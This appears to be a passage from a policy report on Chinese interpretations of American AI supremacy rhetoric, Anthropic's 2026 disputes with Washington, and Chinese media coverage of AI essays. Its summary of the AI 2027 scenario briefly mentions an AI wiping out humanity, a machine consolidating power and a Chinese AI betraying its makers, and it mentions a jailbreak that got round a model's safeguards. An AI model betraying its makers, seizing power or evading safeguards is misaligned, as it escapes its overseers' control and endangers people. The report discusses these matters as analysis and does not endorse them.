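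## How do Chinese scholars explain the supremacy rhetoric?

Chinese scholars are freer than ministry spokespeople to ask why Americans talk about AI supremacy, and they disagree about the answer. Yao Xu and Guo Borui of Fudan University think Amodei is serving Anthropic's business interests and trying to win over the US government. Di Dongsheng of Renmin University thinks Americans pursue superintelligence with something like religious faith. The Xinzhi Observatory, a column on the news site Guancha, treats Amodei's fear of powerful AI as sincere. Sun Chenghao and Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University focus less on motives than on how the rhetoric affects talks between the two governments, now that efforts to make AI safe have become hard to tell apart from efforts to stay ahead in it.

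Much of this writing is about Anthropic, and it draws on two clashes in 2026 between the company and its own government.

### Anthropic's clashes with Washington

The first clash was over what the American military could do with Claude. Yao and Li (2026) published an account, *Anthropic and the Trump Administration in Direct Confrontation*, the day after the dispute reached its peak. In July 2025 Claude had become the first commercial large language model on the military's classified networks. Early in 2026, after a raid targeting the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, the Wall Street Journal reported that the military had built Claude into its intelligence work and simulations through software from the contractor Palantir. Anthropic asked the Pentagon whether this was true, and said it could not accept the use of Claude for mass surveillance of US citizens or for choosing targets to attack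 without a human decision.

On 24 February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Amodei until 5:01 p.m. on the 27th to drop all such limits and allow "all lawful purposes". If Anthropic refused, the Pentagon might label it a "supply chain risk", which would cut it off from federal business. The Pentagon might also use the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law, to requisition and modify Claude. Anthropic refused. About an hour before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology and gave the Pentagon six months to phase it out. Hegseth then said he would apply the label, which Washington had previously reserved for foreign adversaries such as Huawei, according to ChinaTalk's *China Reacts to Anthropic-DoW*. Anthropic sued in March.

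The second clash began on 12 June, the day after Amodei published a long essay on policy, when the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend foreigners' access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreign nationals living in the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. The company had no practical way to sort its users by nationality, so it switched the models off for everyone for several weeks. Officials were worried about a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. Anthropic replied that the problem was narrow and that other companies' models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could already do what the jailbreak made possible.

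### Commercial interest and political alignment

Amodei (2026), in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compares politicians to Treebeard, the tree-like giant in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. AI models had learned in four years to write most of the code at major AI companies, he observes, and governments had not kept up. His proposals fall into five groups:

- **Safety.** Independent testers would examine every model trained with more than a set amount of computing power, and the government could block one that posed an unacceptable risk. He takes aviation safety as his model.
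- **Jobs.** The government would track the jobs lost to AI, reward companies for keeping people in work and redistribute income, perhaps through a universal basic income.
- **Science.** Regulators would speed up approvals in fields such as medicine so that they do not hold back discoveries made with AI.
- **Civil liberties.** The law would protect privacy, give the public AI-enabled legal help and ban the domestic use of fully autonomous weapons.
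- **Foreign policy.** Amodei restates his entente strategy of 2024, with shared supply chains and tighter controls on chips.

Anthropic released two policy papers with the essay, one on regulating the most advanced models and one on job losses, and said it was ready to back the second with significant money, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*.

Yao, secretary-general of Fudan's Center for Global AI Innovative Governance (CGAIG), and Guo replied on 15 June in the center's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026). They argue that safety and profit can reinforce each other, and do so in Anthropic's case, but they do not say that Amodei is lying.

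Yao and Guo's commercial argument starts from the share sale Anthropic was then preparing. Amodei's essay describes catastrophic dangers and lists what his company has done about them. Anthropic supported safety laws in California, New York and Illinois, promised to cover electricity price increases caused by AI, and set up a trust to help keep its management accountable. Yao and Guo think this turns a reputation for safety into an asset that investors can value.

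They also argue that compulsory testing would burden newcomers most, a point Liu Dian of Fudan made again in September. Anthropic already pays for hostile tests and compliance reviews under its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of rules it wrote for itself, so a law requiring them would cost it little extra.

The political part of Yao and Guo's argument is that Anthropic needed to repair relations with the Trump administration after February. Their best evidence is the word "domestic". They write that autonomous weapons are dangerous everywhere, so someone concerned with humanity's safety would want to ban them everywhere. Amodei would ban them only inside the United States, which leaves the American military free to use them on foreigners. They think this turns AI safety into a matter of American domestic security and brings Amodei closer to Trump's "America First". They read his coalition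 of democracies and his chip controls as further signals of loyalty.

The bid failed when the June order came, a day after the essay. Yao and Guo treat this as a lesson about a company that sells worldwide while tying itself to one country's strategy.

The commercial half of this argument is stronger than the political half. Still, the burden on small developers depends on where lawmakers set the threshold for computing power, and a university that trains small models would fall below any threshold meant for the most powerful ones. Developers that give away very large models, such as Moonshot, have the most to fear.

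The word "domestic" does leave a gap in Amodei's proposal, as did Anthropic's February condition on surveillance, which protected only US citizens. But a more ordinary explanation for the word is that the proposal belongs to the part of his essay about governments turning AI on their own people, where a domestic ban is the natural remedy. In February Anthropic also refused to let Claude choose targets by itself, and in Yao's own account of that dispute, the refusal is not limited to American soil. Yao and Guo could answer that a condition in a contract is much weaker than a law.

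It is harder to believe that Amodei was trying to please Trump. He had proposed both the coalition and the chip controls before Trump won the election. His position on chips was closer to the Biden administration's, while Trump's former AI adviser David Sacks wanted Chinese companies to run their systems on American hardware. Amodei also asked for the government to have the power to block models. Trump dismissed such controls that September, writing that the only guardrail America needed was a "STRONG AND SMART" president, according to Forlini's Fortune article *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (2026).

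### The lobbying record and the costs

American companies' lobbying record supports the commercial explanation, although most of the evidence concerns Anthropic's competitors. Transformer quotes Samm Sacks, an American specialist on Chinese technology policy, as saying it is an "open secret" in Washington that you can get anything done by attaching the word China to it. In 2017, Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. The next year Mark Zuckerberg, called before the Senate over a privacy scandal at Facebook, warned that limits on facial recognition would put America behind China.

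In 2024 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website opposing a California bill that would have required safety tests for powerful models. According to the website, the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". In its advice on the White House's 2025 action plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times, and used competition with China to argue for data centres and looser copyright rules. In August 2025 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Andreessen Horowitz launched a political fund that raised over $100 million. One of its aims was to oppose policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority".

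These companies mostly invoked China to avoid regulation or win public money. Anthropic invoked it to ask for chip controls, and also asked for more regulation of its own industry. That is still lobbying, and the company is well connected. Open Philanthropy, a foundation with close links to Anthropic, funded two research organisations that appear to have shaped the Biden administration's thinking on chips, and its former chief executive joined Anthropic's staff in 2025. The foundation, now called Coefficient Giving, is also Transformer's main funder. Several Biden officials who worked on AI policy have joined Anthropic too, according to ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, by the American political scientist Jeffrey Ding. Transformer's history gives no figure for Anthropic's own spending on lobbying.

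Anthropic's decisions to give up business count against a purely commercial explanation. It turned away Chinese-owned customers in 2025, and in February 2026 it chose to lose all its federal work rather than drop two conditions to keep the Pentagon's business. The Chinese business site 36Kr suspected that Anthropic had timed that month's accusations about distillation to help it in the Pentagon negotiations, by reminding officials of the Chinese threat. That would have been an odd tactic, since Anthropic could have kept the contract by dropping the conditions.

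A company may still give up one customer to protect its reputation with others. Before the dispute, Weijin Research, a Chinese analysis firm, had argued that Anthropic's safety-first principle was also a "commercial moat", especially with businesses and governments. Anthropic's refusal in the Pentagon dispute may have impressed some of those businesses. Also in February, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause training whenever a model reached set danger thresholds, and several Chinese commentators cited this as proof that the company compromised its principles under pressure.

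The losses in June were large, but they are weaker evidence of what Anthropic is willing to sacrifice, because it did not choose them.

### Faith in a singularity

Di Dongsheng, deputy dean of Renmin University's School of International Studies in Beijing, gives a very different explanation and applies it to the whole American industry. He wrote his essay for the university's *Overseas Monthly Report* in September 2025, and it is available in English from the newsletter Sinification. In *China's AI Strategy*, Di compares American AI developers to Daoists seeking immortality.

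Di writes that Americans talk of supremacy because they believe a general-purpose language model will one day have a sudden enlightenment and become god-like, a moment they call the singularity. From then on the machine would match the best experts in every field, combine their knowledge and improve itself faster and faster. The country that owned it could crush a rival as a more advanced civilisation crushes a primitive one, in what Di calls a "dimension reduction strike", a term from Liu Cixin's *Three-Body Problem* novels. Di argues that anyone who believes this will be terrified that China might get there first and will stake everything on winning.

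Di thinks AI's abilities may keep approaching the singularity without ever reaching it, and that the dream of reaching it mainly comforts an American industry whose Chinese competitors are overtaking it. He compares the AI boom with the internet bubble of 1999 and expects it to burst between 2026 and 2030. He says the Chinese do not believe in gods, and he pictures their AI as an old craftsman rather than an immortal. In his account, they follow a path he calls "AI plus", in which many companies build tools for mines, ports, hospitals and workshops and live on what customers pay.

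Di then proposes a way for China to win, which he likens to Mao Zedong's strategy of "encircling the cities from the countryside". During the civil war, Mao built up strength in rural areas before he challenged the cities. Di's countryside is developing countries, and programmers everywhere who will use a good model if it is free. He recommends that China use state subsidies, finance and diplomatic pressure to get as many of them as possible onto Chinese AI. He calls for a "land-grabbing" mentality, with China taking these markets as cheaply as it can, and at a loss if necessary. Once these users rely on Chinese models, he argues, the American companies will have lost the monopoly they hoped for.

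This is plainly a plan for supremacy. Di argues that Americans are mistaken about where victory will come from, but never suggests that China should not want to prevail. A minister in Jakarta or Nairobi would learn more from Di than from the 2025 action plan about what Beijing might want in return for its open models.

His comparison with religion has support outside China. Ding, who teaches at George Washington University and goes to church most weeks, found the same habits in Anthropic's May 2026 paper on two futures for AI: faith in unquestioned beliefs, claims to special knowledge and a refusal to consider contrary evidence. He points out that the expected date for transformative AI had slipped to 2028 since Amodei's essay on DeepSeek, and compares this with Christians who keep announcing that the end times are near. He says that throughout his years in the field, forecasts have always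 put AGI about two years away. His research found that earlier inventions, including electricity, took decades to change economies and armies.

Since then the evidence has favoured the believers. Di wrote that some companies had found AI slower at coding than their own programmers. Nine months later Amodei said that AI wrote most of the code at major AI companies. Zhang reported that Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek researcher who despises Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that AI would probably match him within a year at the specialised programming he had spent years perfecting. None of this proves that a singularity is coming, and Ding may still be right that economies and armies will take years to absorb the technology. But people who expect AI to keep improving quickly can now point to results, so calling their view a faith is less fair than it was.

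Di's views are also closer to the Americans' than he admits. He predicts that AI will destroy jobs without creating many new ones, bring the abundance that Marx expected of communism, and divide humanity into those who control AI and those it controls. In her introduction to the translation, Rebecca Arcesati calls Xi's hope that AI can fix all of China's problems "no less messianic" than American hopes for superintelligence.

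A larger problem with Di's explanation is that many Americans who want supremacy don't believe AGI is imminent. Sriram Krishnan, an AI adviser in the White House, called imminent AGI "a distraction", according to Transformer, and his colleague Sacks defined victory as a world that runs on American technology. Their goal resembles Di's own strategy for China. The explanation fits Aschenbrenner and, in part, Amodei, but not an administration that mostly means market share when it says "whoever wins AI wins".

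### Fear of powerful AI in anyone's hands

In February 2026 most Chinese commentators enjoyed Anthropic's troubles. The company that had warned Washington about China was now a security risk itself. Guancha's Guanxin column called Anthropic a thief crying thief, because it had trained its models on other people's writing without permission before it complained about distillation. The Xinzhi Observatory, another Guancha column, disagreed with the common view that Anthropic was simply hypocritical. ChinaTalk translated part of the column's argument.

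According to the column, Amodei's central claim is that highly capable AI is dangerous in itself, whichever country has it. Without limits, anyone who holds such a system can use it for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. The column traces this view to effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to work out how to do the most good, and to longtermism, the idea that the distant future should weigh heavily in what people do now. If the danger appears once AI passes a certain level of ability, its makers have to build in the limits before they release it.

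This explains how Anthropic could quarrel with China and the Pentagon in the same week. It wanted to keep Chinese laboratories from copying Claude's abilities without its safeguards, and the American military from removing those safeguards. The column says Anthropic "draws red lines in both directions". It adds that the company has "objectively speaking" joined America's story of a technological contest with China, but that it started from a fear that dangerous abilities would spread.

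The column accounts for Anthropic's refusal to sign in February better than any other Chinese explanation. If the company had cared only about money or only about defeating China, it would have been willing to sign and arm the Pentagon. The column is also unusual in crediting Amodei with beliefs of his own.

But the column covers only half of Amodei's convictions. He also cares which country has the most powerful AI. The Atlantic Council's *Chinese narratives around Anthropic highlight contradictions for the US* (2026) quotes him comparing the sale of advanced chips to China with "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea". Anthropic's limited trust in the American government does not extend to China's. It put Claude on the US military's classified networks before the quarrel, and it never offered the Chinese army a contract with the same two conditions.

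Leaving out Amodei's preference for democracy makes him a more sympathetic figure for Chinese readers. It also means the column does not address whether he is right to think one-party rule makes powerful AI more dangerous.

### Safety and advantage mixed together

The Tsinghua scholars work at the university's Center for International Security and Strategy, where Xiao Qian is deputy director. Xiao's *US-China AI race must strike a balance between security and openness* argues that international discussions of AI used to be about ethics, transparency and safety, but that competition between states now shapes them. Governance is still about reducing risks, Xiao writes, but it is "also about managing strategic advantage". Xiao warns that too much talk of security could split the world's technology into rival blocs, raise costs for everyone and make it harder for governments to cooperate.

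In *AI Competition and Consensus*, a video interview from January, Sun (2026) links the rivalry to concerns over technology controls and proliferation. A single chip ban can both control who gets the technology and limit the spread of dangerous capabilities, so a Chinese official who hears an American call it a safety measure has no good way to tell which purpose came first. Sun remains fairly hopeful. He says the two countries share important interests, and he wants to bring in other governments and include what Washington and Beijing agree on in wider international frameworks.

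Li Yan, of the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations in Beijing, provides an example of this confusion. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model that could find and exploit weaknesses in software by itself, and said it would not release the model to the public for fear of misuse. It gave access to the American and British governments and to partners such as Amazon, Apple and Google. In *AI's Mythos Moment Arrives*, Li (2026) called this arrangement "an exclusive AI club" and an attempt to preserve America's lead by keeping others out.

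Li may be right about the effect, since the club's members could repair their software first. But a company that sincerely feared misuse would have done much the same, because it could not give everyone a tool for breaking into computers and would have started with those it trusted. The decision is therefore poor evidence about Anthropic's motive either way. Li concluded that China urgently needs its own technology.

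Officials have mixed the two aims as well. In June 2026 the Trump administration issued an executive order and a memorandum that both treated AI safety as part of national security, according to a Chinese-language article from CISS, the Tsinghua centre. The article welcomes the growing agreement in Washington and Beijing that safety matters, but says distrust between them is also growing.

There is some evidence that dialogue suffered. *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) notes that the two governments held official talks on AI in May 2024 and then none for more than two years, during which the technology changed enormously. Samm Sacks was in Shanghai when the White House released its 2025 action plan. Transformer reports that a Chinese participant at a meeting there complained that the plan's opening line, about a race for global dominance, made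 life very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety measures. This is one remark, retold by an American, but it describes the harm Xiao has in mind.

The talks resumed without any improvement in the rhetoric, though. Trump and Xi agreed in May 2026 to start a new dialogue, the same month that Anthropic asked Washington to hold China back. Their September summit went ahead days after the quarrel over Amodei's essay, and they planned another round of AI talks by November. Lee (2026) observes in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* that neither side agreed to slow anything down and that Trump still said he meant to outpace China.

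Heated language therefore did not prevent the two governments from talking. It may have limited what they could agree on, but so did unresolved practical questions. Before the summit, Paul Triolo, an adviser on technology policy, told Forlini that the two sides had not settled the role of government, which models to test, or how to test them. Officials would have to work through those questions even without the supremacy rhetoric.

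### What happens to companies that invoke national security

Several Chinese authors, whichever explanation they favour, conclude from these events that an AI company that invokes national security strengthens the state's claim to control it. In their account, the company tells its government that its product will decide the contest with China, hoping for contracts, protection from competitors or helpful rules. Once the government believes AI is that important, officials will not let a private company decide how the army uses it or which foreigners may buy it.

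The Atlantic Council found this argument across Chinese official, semi-official and social media in the weeks after the Pentagon dispute. The researcher Gao Lingyun called national security "a political tool aimed at making enterprises serve its own interests". Yao and Guo applied the argument to the events of June and warned that companies which depend too much on state power can be caught when that power expands.

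The events of June support the scholars' explanation better than those of February do. Anthropic had helped make the case for export controls by urging Washington for years to use them against China, and in June the Commerce Department used them to shut down Anthropic's own models.

In February, by contrast, Washington punished the company that refused its terms, although others had talked at least as much about beating China. Palantir and Scale AI had promoted the race for years and received contracts. Hegseth could also threaten Anthropic with a Cold War law, and he would probably have wanted unrestricted use of a good model whatever its maker had said about China. The rhetoric may have made his demand easier to justify, but Anthropic's refusal caused the break.

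Some Chinese writers also see the June order as the latest attempt to contain China. Wang and Zhang (2026) wrote in *Governance walls shouldn't hold back the future of AI*, published in China Daily, that the order echoed the Cold War and that such controls were "naive and futile". The order is a strange example of containment because Anthropic already refused to serve China, so the order did most harm to its customers in the United States and friendly countries.

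The Atlantic Council notes the irony that American officials have long made the same argument about China. They cite its National Intelligence Law and Data Security Law, which allow the state to demand help and data from Chinese companies, as a reason not to trust Chinese technology. Chinese authors now ask why anyone should trust American AI if the Pentagon can requisition it. That is a fair question for foreign customers, but it applies at least as much to Chinese AI.

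Anthropic was able to publicly refuse its government and sue it, and more than 550 Google and OpenAI employees signed a letter supporting the company. It is hard to imagine a Chinese company doing the same. On a Taiwanese forum quoted by ChinaTalk, one user asked whether Liang Wenfeng, who runs DeepSeek, would dare to tell the Chinese army what it could use his models for. Many Chinese commentators think their country settled years ago whether companies can set limits for the military, since nobody there had pretended they could, and some seem to think the United States is only catching up.

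Anthropic warned that the Chinese Communist Party would have had first access to a model like Mythos if a Chinese laboratory had built it. Ding thinks this warning has some merit, because Chinese rules require companies to report software flaws they find to the government. But he also cites research that found the rules vague about who must report and how serious a flaw must be. Yao and Guo do not discuss these rules. They criticise Amodei for leaving foreigners exposed to autonomous weapons but do not say whether China would accept a worldwide ban on such weapons.

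### What these authors can publish

Chinese censorship affects all of this writing, but there is little direct evidence of how. The clearest example is in the engineer Liu Shengyu's blog post attacking Anthropic. Zhang reported that Liu began to describe a political future for China in which AI brings communism, then broke off and told readers he was worried the post would not get past the censors.

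The scholars' jobs give them other reasons to be careful. Yao runs a centre that follows Chinese AI diplomacy closely and has praised Beijing's proposals. Di often meets officials from the planning agency, the foreign ministry, the industry ministry and the Party's department for relations with foreign parties. A scholar in that position may know more about what officials think, but also has more to lose by embarrassing them.

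Explanations tend to be less informative the closer their authors are to the official press. Ding Gang is a senior editor at People's Daily and a fellow at a Renmin University institute. In Global Times' *What is behind the rise of 'China AI threat' narrative* (2025), he attributes American warnings to Cold War habits and a fear of losing hegemony, and he compares chip controls with CoCom, the Western committee that kept advanced technology from communist countries. The comparison is reasonable, but the column adds nothing to the official position, and he wrote it in English for foreign readers.

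Authors writing in Chinese have been bolder. Di wrote that university degrees would lose their value and that work would become a privilege. He even proposed judging whether a country's socialism is real by how wide a gap it allows between the people who control AI and the people AI controls, though he did not apply this test to any country by name. Guancha published one column calling Anthropic hypocritical and another calling it sincere. These authors would disagree less if the propaganda authorities had imposed a single explanation of American motives.

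Like the state media, none of these scholars considers whether Amodei could be right that AI would help the Party repress people. Some may think the claim too absurd to discuss or irrelevant to their subject. But a scholar in China who found it persuasive could hardly publish an article saying so, so their silence is not evidence that Chinese scholars have examined the claim and rejected it.

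## What do Chinese readers learn of these essays?

Chinese engineers, investors and students mostly learn of American essays on AI through online summaries and translations, rather than through ministries or university journals. Two studies of this coverage found that it conveys the warnings about dangerous AI fairly faithfully but often omits what the essays say about China. Before September 2026, a reader could easily learn why Amodei fears powerful AI without learning that he wants China to have less of it.

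### Sixty-one articles on four essays

Calvin Duff, a British diplomat on sabbatical, did the larger study during a fellowship at the Centre for the Governance of AI, and AI Frontiers published it in May 2026. He collected 61 pieces from mainland Chinese media about four texts, all of which expect superintelligence within a few years:

- *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner's case for keeping America far ahead.
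- *Superintelligence Strategy*, in which Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that states may deter one another from building superintelligence.
- *AI 2027*, a scenario by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues about a race between an American company and a Chinese one. In one ending AI wipes out humanity. In the other, a small American committee gets its AI under control just in time and strikes a deal with a weaker Chinese superintelligence.
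- *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei's essay of January 2026 on the main risks of powerful AI. He warns in it that the Chinese Communist Party has a clear path to an "AI-enabled totalitarian nightmare".

*Superintelligence Strategy* attracted only six articles, *Situational Awareness* 13, and the other two more than 20 each. Duff thinks the rise over time shows growing Chinese interest in transformative AI, perhaps helped by DeepSeek's success in early 2025. That is plausible, but some of the attention had little to do with the essays' arguments. *Situational Awareness* got a second wave of coverage about a year after it came out because Aschenbrenner's hedge fund was making money.

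Most of the articles had between 1,000 and 100,000 views, and six had more. Duff estimates that *AI 2027* and Amodei's essay each reached over a million readers in total, and that each of the others reached hundreds of thousands. The busiest discussions were on the question-and-answer site Zhihu, where threads on Amodei's essay drew nearly 280,000 views and those on *AI 2027* nearly 200,000. These audiences are small for a country of 1.4 billion people, but large for long essays about a technology that does not exist yet.

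Duff classed 85% of the pieces as neutral, meaning they took no position on the essay they described. He also calls the coverage serious and sympathetic, but the 85% figure alone doesn't show that, because a website that translates an essay without comment may agree with it or may only want the traffic. His individual examples are better evidence of sympathy. The WeChat account AI Era called Amodei "gentle and elegant" the day after he published an essay attacking the Party. One Zhihu user compared humanity to passengers discussing dinner in the back of a car whose front wheels have already gone over a cliff.

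State media hardly covered these essays. The Paper, a state-owned news site in Shanghai, carried pieces on *AI 2027* and on Amodei's essay, and a state-backed think tank discussed *Superintelligence Strategy*. Commercial outlets such as Sina Finance, 21st Century Business Herald and Wall Street News (华尔街见闻, a Chinese provider of financial news) published most of the other coverage.

### What the summaries left out

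Only 43% of the 61 pieces mentioned competition between the United States and China, and nearly all of those did so in passing, although Duff considers it a central theme of all four texts. The share was 60% for pieces on *AI 2027* and 18% for pieces on *The Adolescence of Technology*. These samples are small, and 18% is about four articles.

The difference between the two probably has an innocent cause as well as a political one. *AI 2027* has a Chinese company in its plot, so retelling the story without China takes some effort. Amodei discusses many risks, so a short summary has to leave something out. But he also accuses the Party by name, which is much harder to publish in China than a statement that two countries are competing.

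Some omissions were too precise to be mere shortening. Wall Street News published a nearly complete translation of Amodei's essay that kept his general points about how authoritarian governments could misuse AI but left out the paragraph that singles out the Party as a threat. A headhunting firm's translation replaced "CCP" with "large state entities". Another outlet, 硅星GenAI, wrote of "misuse for seizing power" without saying whose misuse Amodei had in mind.

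An earlier study, *Early Chinese Language Media Coverage of the AI 2027 Report*, follows one text much more closely. It covers nine articles, videos and discussions, mainly from 4 to 7 April 2025, the first days after *AI 2027* came out. AI Era published an article within a day, with a timeline running from the "world's most expensive AI" in late 2025 to a machine consolidating its power in December 2027. The timeline doesn't mention China, although in the original scenario Chinese spies steal an American model and Beijing merges its AI research around one company.

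Sina Finance and The Paper then ran the same article, so three outlets left out China because of one decision at AI Era. Copying seems to have been common, because several of the nine pieces make the same mistake of describing *AI 2027* as 76 pages long, when it has 71. A count of articles that omit China will therefore overstate how many editors chose to omit it.

Writers who kept the parts about China made them safer to publish. The blogger Liu Wei covered the theft of the model, and even the Chinese AI that betrays its makers, but called China 东大, roughly "East Big". A post on the programmers' site Juejin, viewed 24 times in its first two weeks, labelled *AI 2027* "a science fiction article" and then retold it more faithfully than anyone else, including its references to Taiwan.

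The Zhihu discussion of *AI 2027* was both faithful to the scenario and widely read, with more than 155,000 views within days. Its users argued openly about the race with China and the chip controls. Many objected that the scenario was biased against their country. One asked why former OpenAI staff hated China when, by his figure, Chinese immigrants made up 28% of OpenAI. Others thought the scenario was meant to influence American policy. These readers had evidently read the English original, since the only full Chinese translation the study found had 105 views.

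### Who decides on the cuts?

According to both studies, the most likely explanation for the cuts is self-censorship. The four texts are freely accessible in mainland China, and the *AI 2027* website opens without a VPN to get around the national firewall, even though the scenario includes a coup against the Party. If propaganda officials had ordered outlets to hide these ideas, they would presumably have blocked the originals first. The cuts also vary widely between outlets, as they would if each editor were guessing what might get an account deleted.

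This doesn't rule out instructions in particular cases. The Paper belongs to the state, and nobody outside it knows whether its editors chose AI Era's article because it already avoided the subject or had guidance to avoid it themselves. Both studies also collected only articles that were still online. If censors had removed a franker article within hours, neither study would have counted it, so both may understate the state's role.

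A third explanation, from Duff, is that Chinese audiences would rather read about new technology than about geopolitics. He thinks this helps explain why so few outlets covered *Superintelligence Strategy*, which is mostly about deterrence. This preference could also explain why many summaries stick to technical milestones, but not why a translator would keep thousands of words of Amodei and remove one paragraph, or look for another way to say "CCP". The Zhihu users who complained at length about American bias were also evidently interested in geopolitics.

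Some omissions that look like censorship may have other causes. A user of the video site Bilibili posted 46 minutes of a three-hour interview with two *AI 2027* authors, without the section called "Race with China". *Early Chinese Language Media Coverage of the AI 2027 Report* treats this as an editorial choice, but the uploader may simply have stopped subtitling. The upload consists of the interview's first four sections in order, and it also lacks the later section on misalignment, meaning AI that pursues goals its makers did not intend.

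### Two audiences for the same essay

Officials can read the English texts instead of these summaries, and those whose job is to follow American policy have every reason to read the passages on chips and the Party. In January 2026, an engineer reading Wall Street News would have seen a thoughtful man worried about losing control of AI, while an official reading the original would also have seen him ask for limits on what China can buy. This difference may partly explain why AI Era could write so warmly about someone whom state media treat as an opponent.

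The cuts may also have made Amodei's motives harder to understand. Many Chinese commentators attribute his position on export controls to profit. Readers who haven't seen his argument that AI could make one-party rule permanent are missing his main stated reason for wanting democracies to lead, which leaves commercial interest as the obvious explanation. Neither study tested this, so it remains a guess.

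Duff thinks Chinese developers are less likely to build advanced AI in ignorance of the danger of losing control, and that Western negotiators can assume their technically literate counterparts already know the basic arguments. The second point seems reasonable for people who follow AI closely. He also suggests that commentators at outlets like AI Era and Synced may influence policymakers and staff at leading AI companies. Here he relies on Sheehan's research into how China makes regulations, because view counts don't show whether any official or laboratory director read the articles, let alone agreed with them.

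The press is a poor guide to government policy. Duff takes the varied coverage to mean that Beijing had no single official story about transformative AI in the spring of 2026, but the state may tolerate an essay for other reasons. The earlier study suggests that censors care most about material that could bring people out to protest, and a scenario about superintelligence is unlikely to do that, even if a million people read about it. Beijing could therefore leave such articles alone whether it was investing heavily in AGI or ignoring it.

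### Did coverage change after September 2026?

Both studies ended before Amodei called for a slower pace that September, and the foreign ministry and Global Times replied. Nobody has repeated Duff's count since, but a handful of articles from the days after the call suggest that the first reports still followed the old pattern, while the commentary no longer did.

The first reports again left China out, though this means little because they were such short news flashes. Wall Street News' *Anthropic首席执行官：必须放慢人工智能模型改进的速度* gave Amodei's two reasons for alarm. The business outlet Yicai's *Anthropic联合创始人兼首席执行官：必须放慢提升AI模型能力的速度* (2026) had only two sentences, both about safety.

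The longer pieces were still open to Amodei's warnings. *Anthropic首席执行官撰文呼吁放缓前沿AI进展，马斯克赞同*, a long translation by the Sina Finance blogger 瓦砾村夫 (2026), appeared about an hour after the original. It kept his fear of leaving AI "in the hands of authoritarian powers" and his wish to preserve America's lead. Wall Street News had also kept general language about authoritarian governments in January, so this doesn't show that translators had become bolder. *Anthropic CEO谈放缓AI研发*, by Long Yue of Wall Street News, reported sympathetically on Amodei's CBS interview, including his father's death from hepatitis C and his remark that he would rather be mocked for strict safeguards than learn that someone had used Claude to kill people.

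Other readers learned of the essay through financial news. Caixin's *全球芯片、AI股齐跌 Anthropic、OpenAI等呼吁放缓AI引发恐慌* (2026) led with the fall in chip and AI shares, and reassured investors by citing an analyst firm's view that slowing down is not the same as pausing.

Within two days, though, commentators were focusing on America's lead. Guancha complained in its headline that Americans drag China into the argument whether or not they want to slow AI down. It explained that Amodei's proposed slowdown depended on America keeping its lead, and listed the restrictions he wanted. Gongfu Caijing, a popular finance account, put his condition plainly: I can slow down, but first you have to be left far behind. Mu Yang, writing on the business site Huxiu, called the speed limit and the containment of China two sides of the same menu.

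None of these writers needed courage to say so. Global Times had already accused Amodei of trying to contain China, which made the subject safe to discuss, and it was hard to avoid because he had made an American lead part of his plan. So the change is probably due more to the essay and the official response than to any new freedom for editors.

The commentators did not dismiss the danger either. Mu wrote that Amodei's reasons for slowing down were sound. He added that when the leaders of a race all ask for a speed limit, either there is a cliff ahead or they want to keep their lead for good. He suspected that both were true, and that Anthropic also wanted to explain away slower growth before its share sale. She Zongming, in DoNews' *AI是《九阴真经》，但Dario Amodei不是王重阳*, compared advanced AI to a secret martial arts manual in a Jin Yong novel, which gives great power but can drive its student mad.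 He thought the fear was justified, but objected that the master who wins the manual in the novel locks it away, while Amodei sells his. These commentaries are less neutral than most of the coverage in Duff's sample, and engage more with what Amodei proposed.

Hu Xijin, a former editor of Global Times, called Amodei the most anti-China figure in American AI in *胡锡进：阿莫迪要让AI前沿减速成为束缚中国AI发展的牢笼* (2026), and accused him of turning the slowdown into a cage for Chinese companies. Yet he opened by acknowledging that some people in Chinese technology circles followed Amodei's reasoning and saw it as a way to protect humanity. Hu said he respected them and believed that Amodei sincerely wanted to reduce the risk. He wrote to warn them about the rest of the plan, which suggests that the safety argument had won some Chinese support on its merits, although he doesn't say how many people he meant.

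Guancha and Hu gave their readers much of what earlier summaries had left out, including the chip controls and the aim of staying ahead. Neither discussed whether AI could help the Party repress people. Chinese readers could now learn from their own media that Amodei wants to hold China back, but would still mostly have to read him in English to find out why he thinks one-party rule makes powerful AI more dangerous.

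## How does Beijing answer the claim that AI will decide military power?

Much of the American case for AI supremacy rests on the claim, made by Amodei and Aschenbrenner among others, that whoever leads in AI will gain military superiority. Chinese defence officials reply that no country should seek that kind of advantage. They don't claim that AI matters little in war, and Xi has told the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, to use more of it. Officers who write about AI in the Chinese military press mostly expect gains that build up over years, though some think those gains could settle a war.

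### The defence ministry's statements

On 11 March 2026 a reporter asked the defence ministry's spokesperson, Jiang Bin, about the Pentagon's demand for unrestricted use of American companies' AI, and mentioned American use of AI in operations against Venezuela and Iran. AFP's *China warns US AI military use can create 'Terminator' world* (2026) reports that the Pentagon had by then blacklisted Anthropic for refusing the demand. Jiang answered that giving algorithms power over life and death weakens ethical restraint and could bring about a disaster like the one in the film *The Terminator*. In the ministry's bilingual text, he opposes using a lead in AI "to pursue absolute military dominance" or to harm other countries' sovereignty and territorial security.

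The word behind "dominance" is 霸权, the "hegemony" of the other ministries' complaints.

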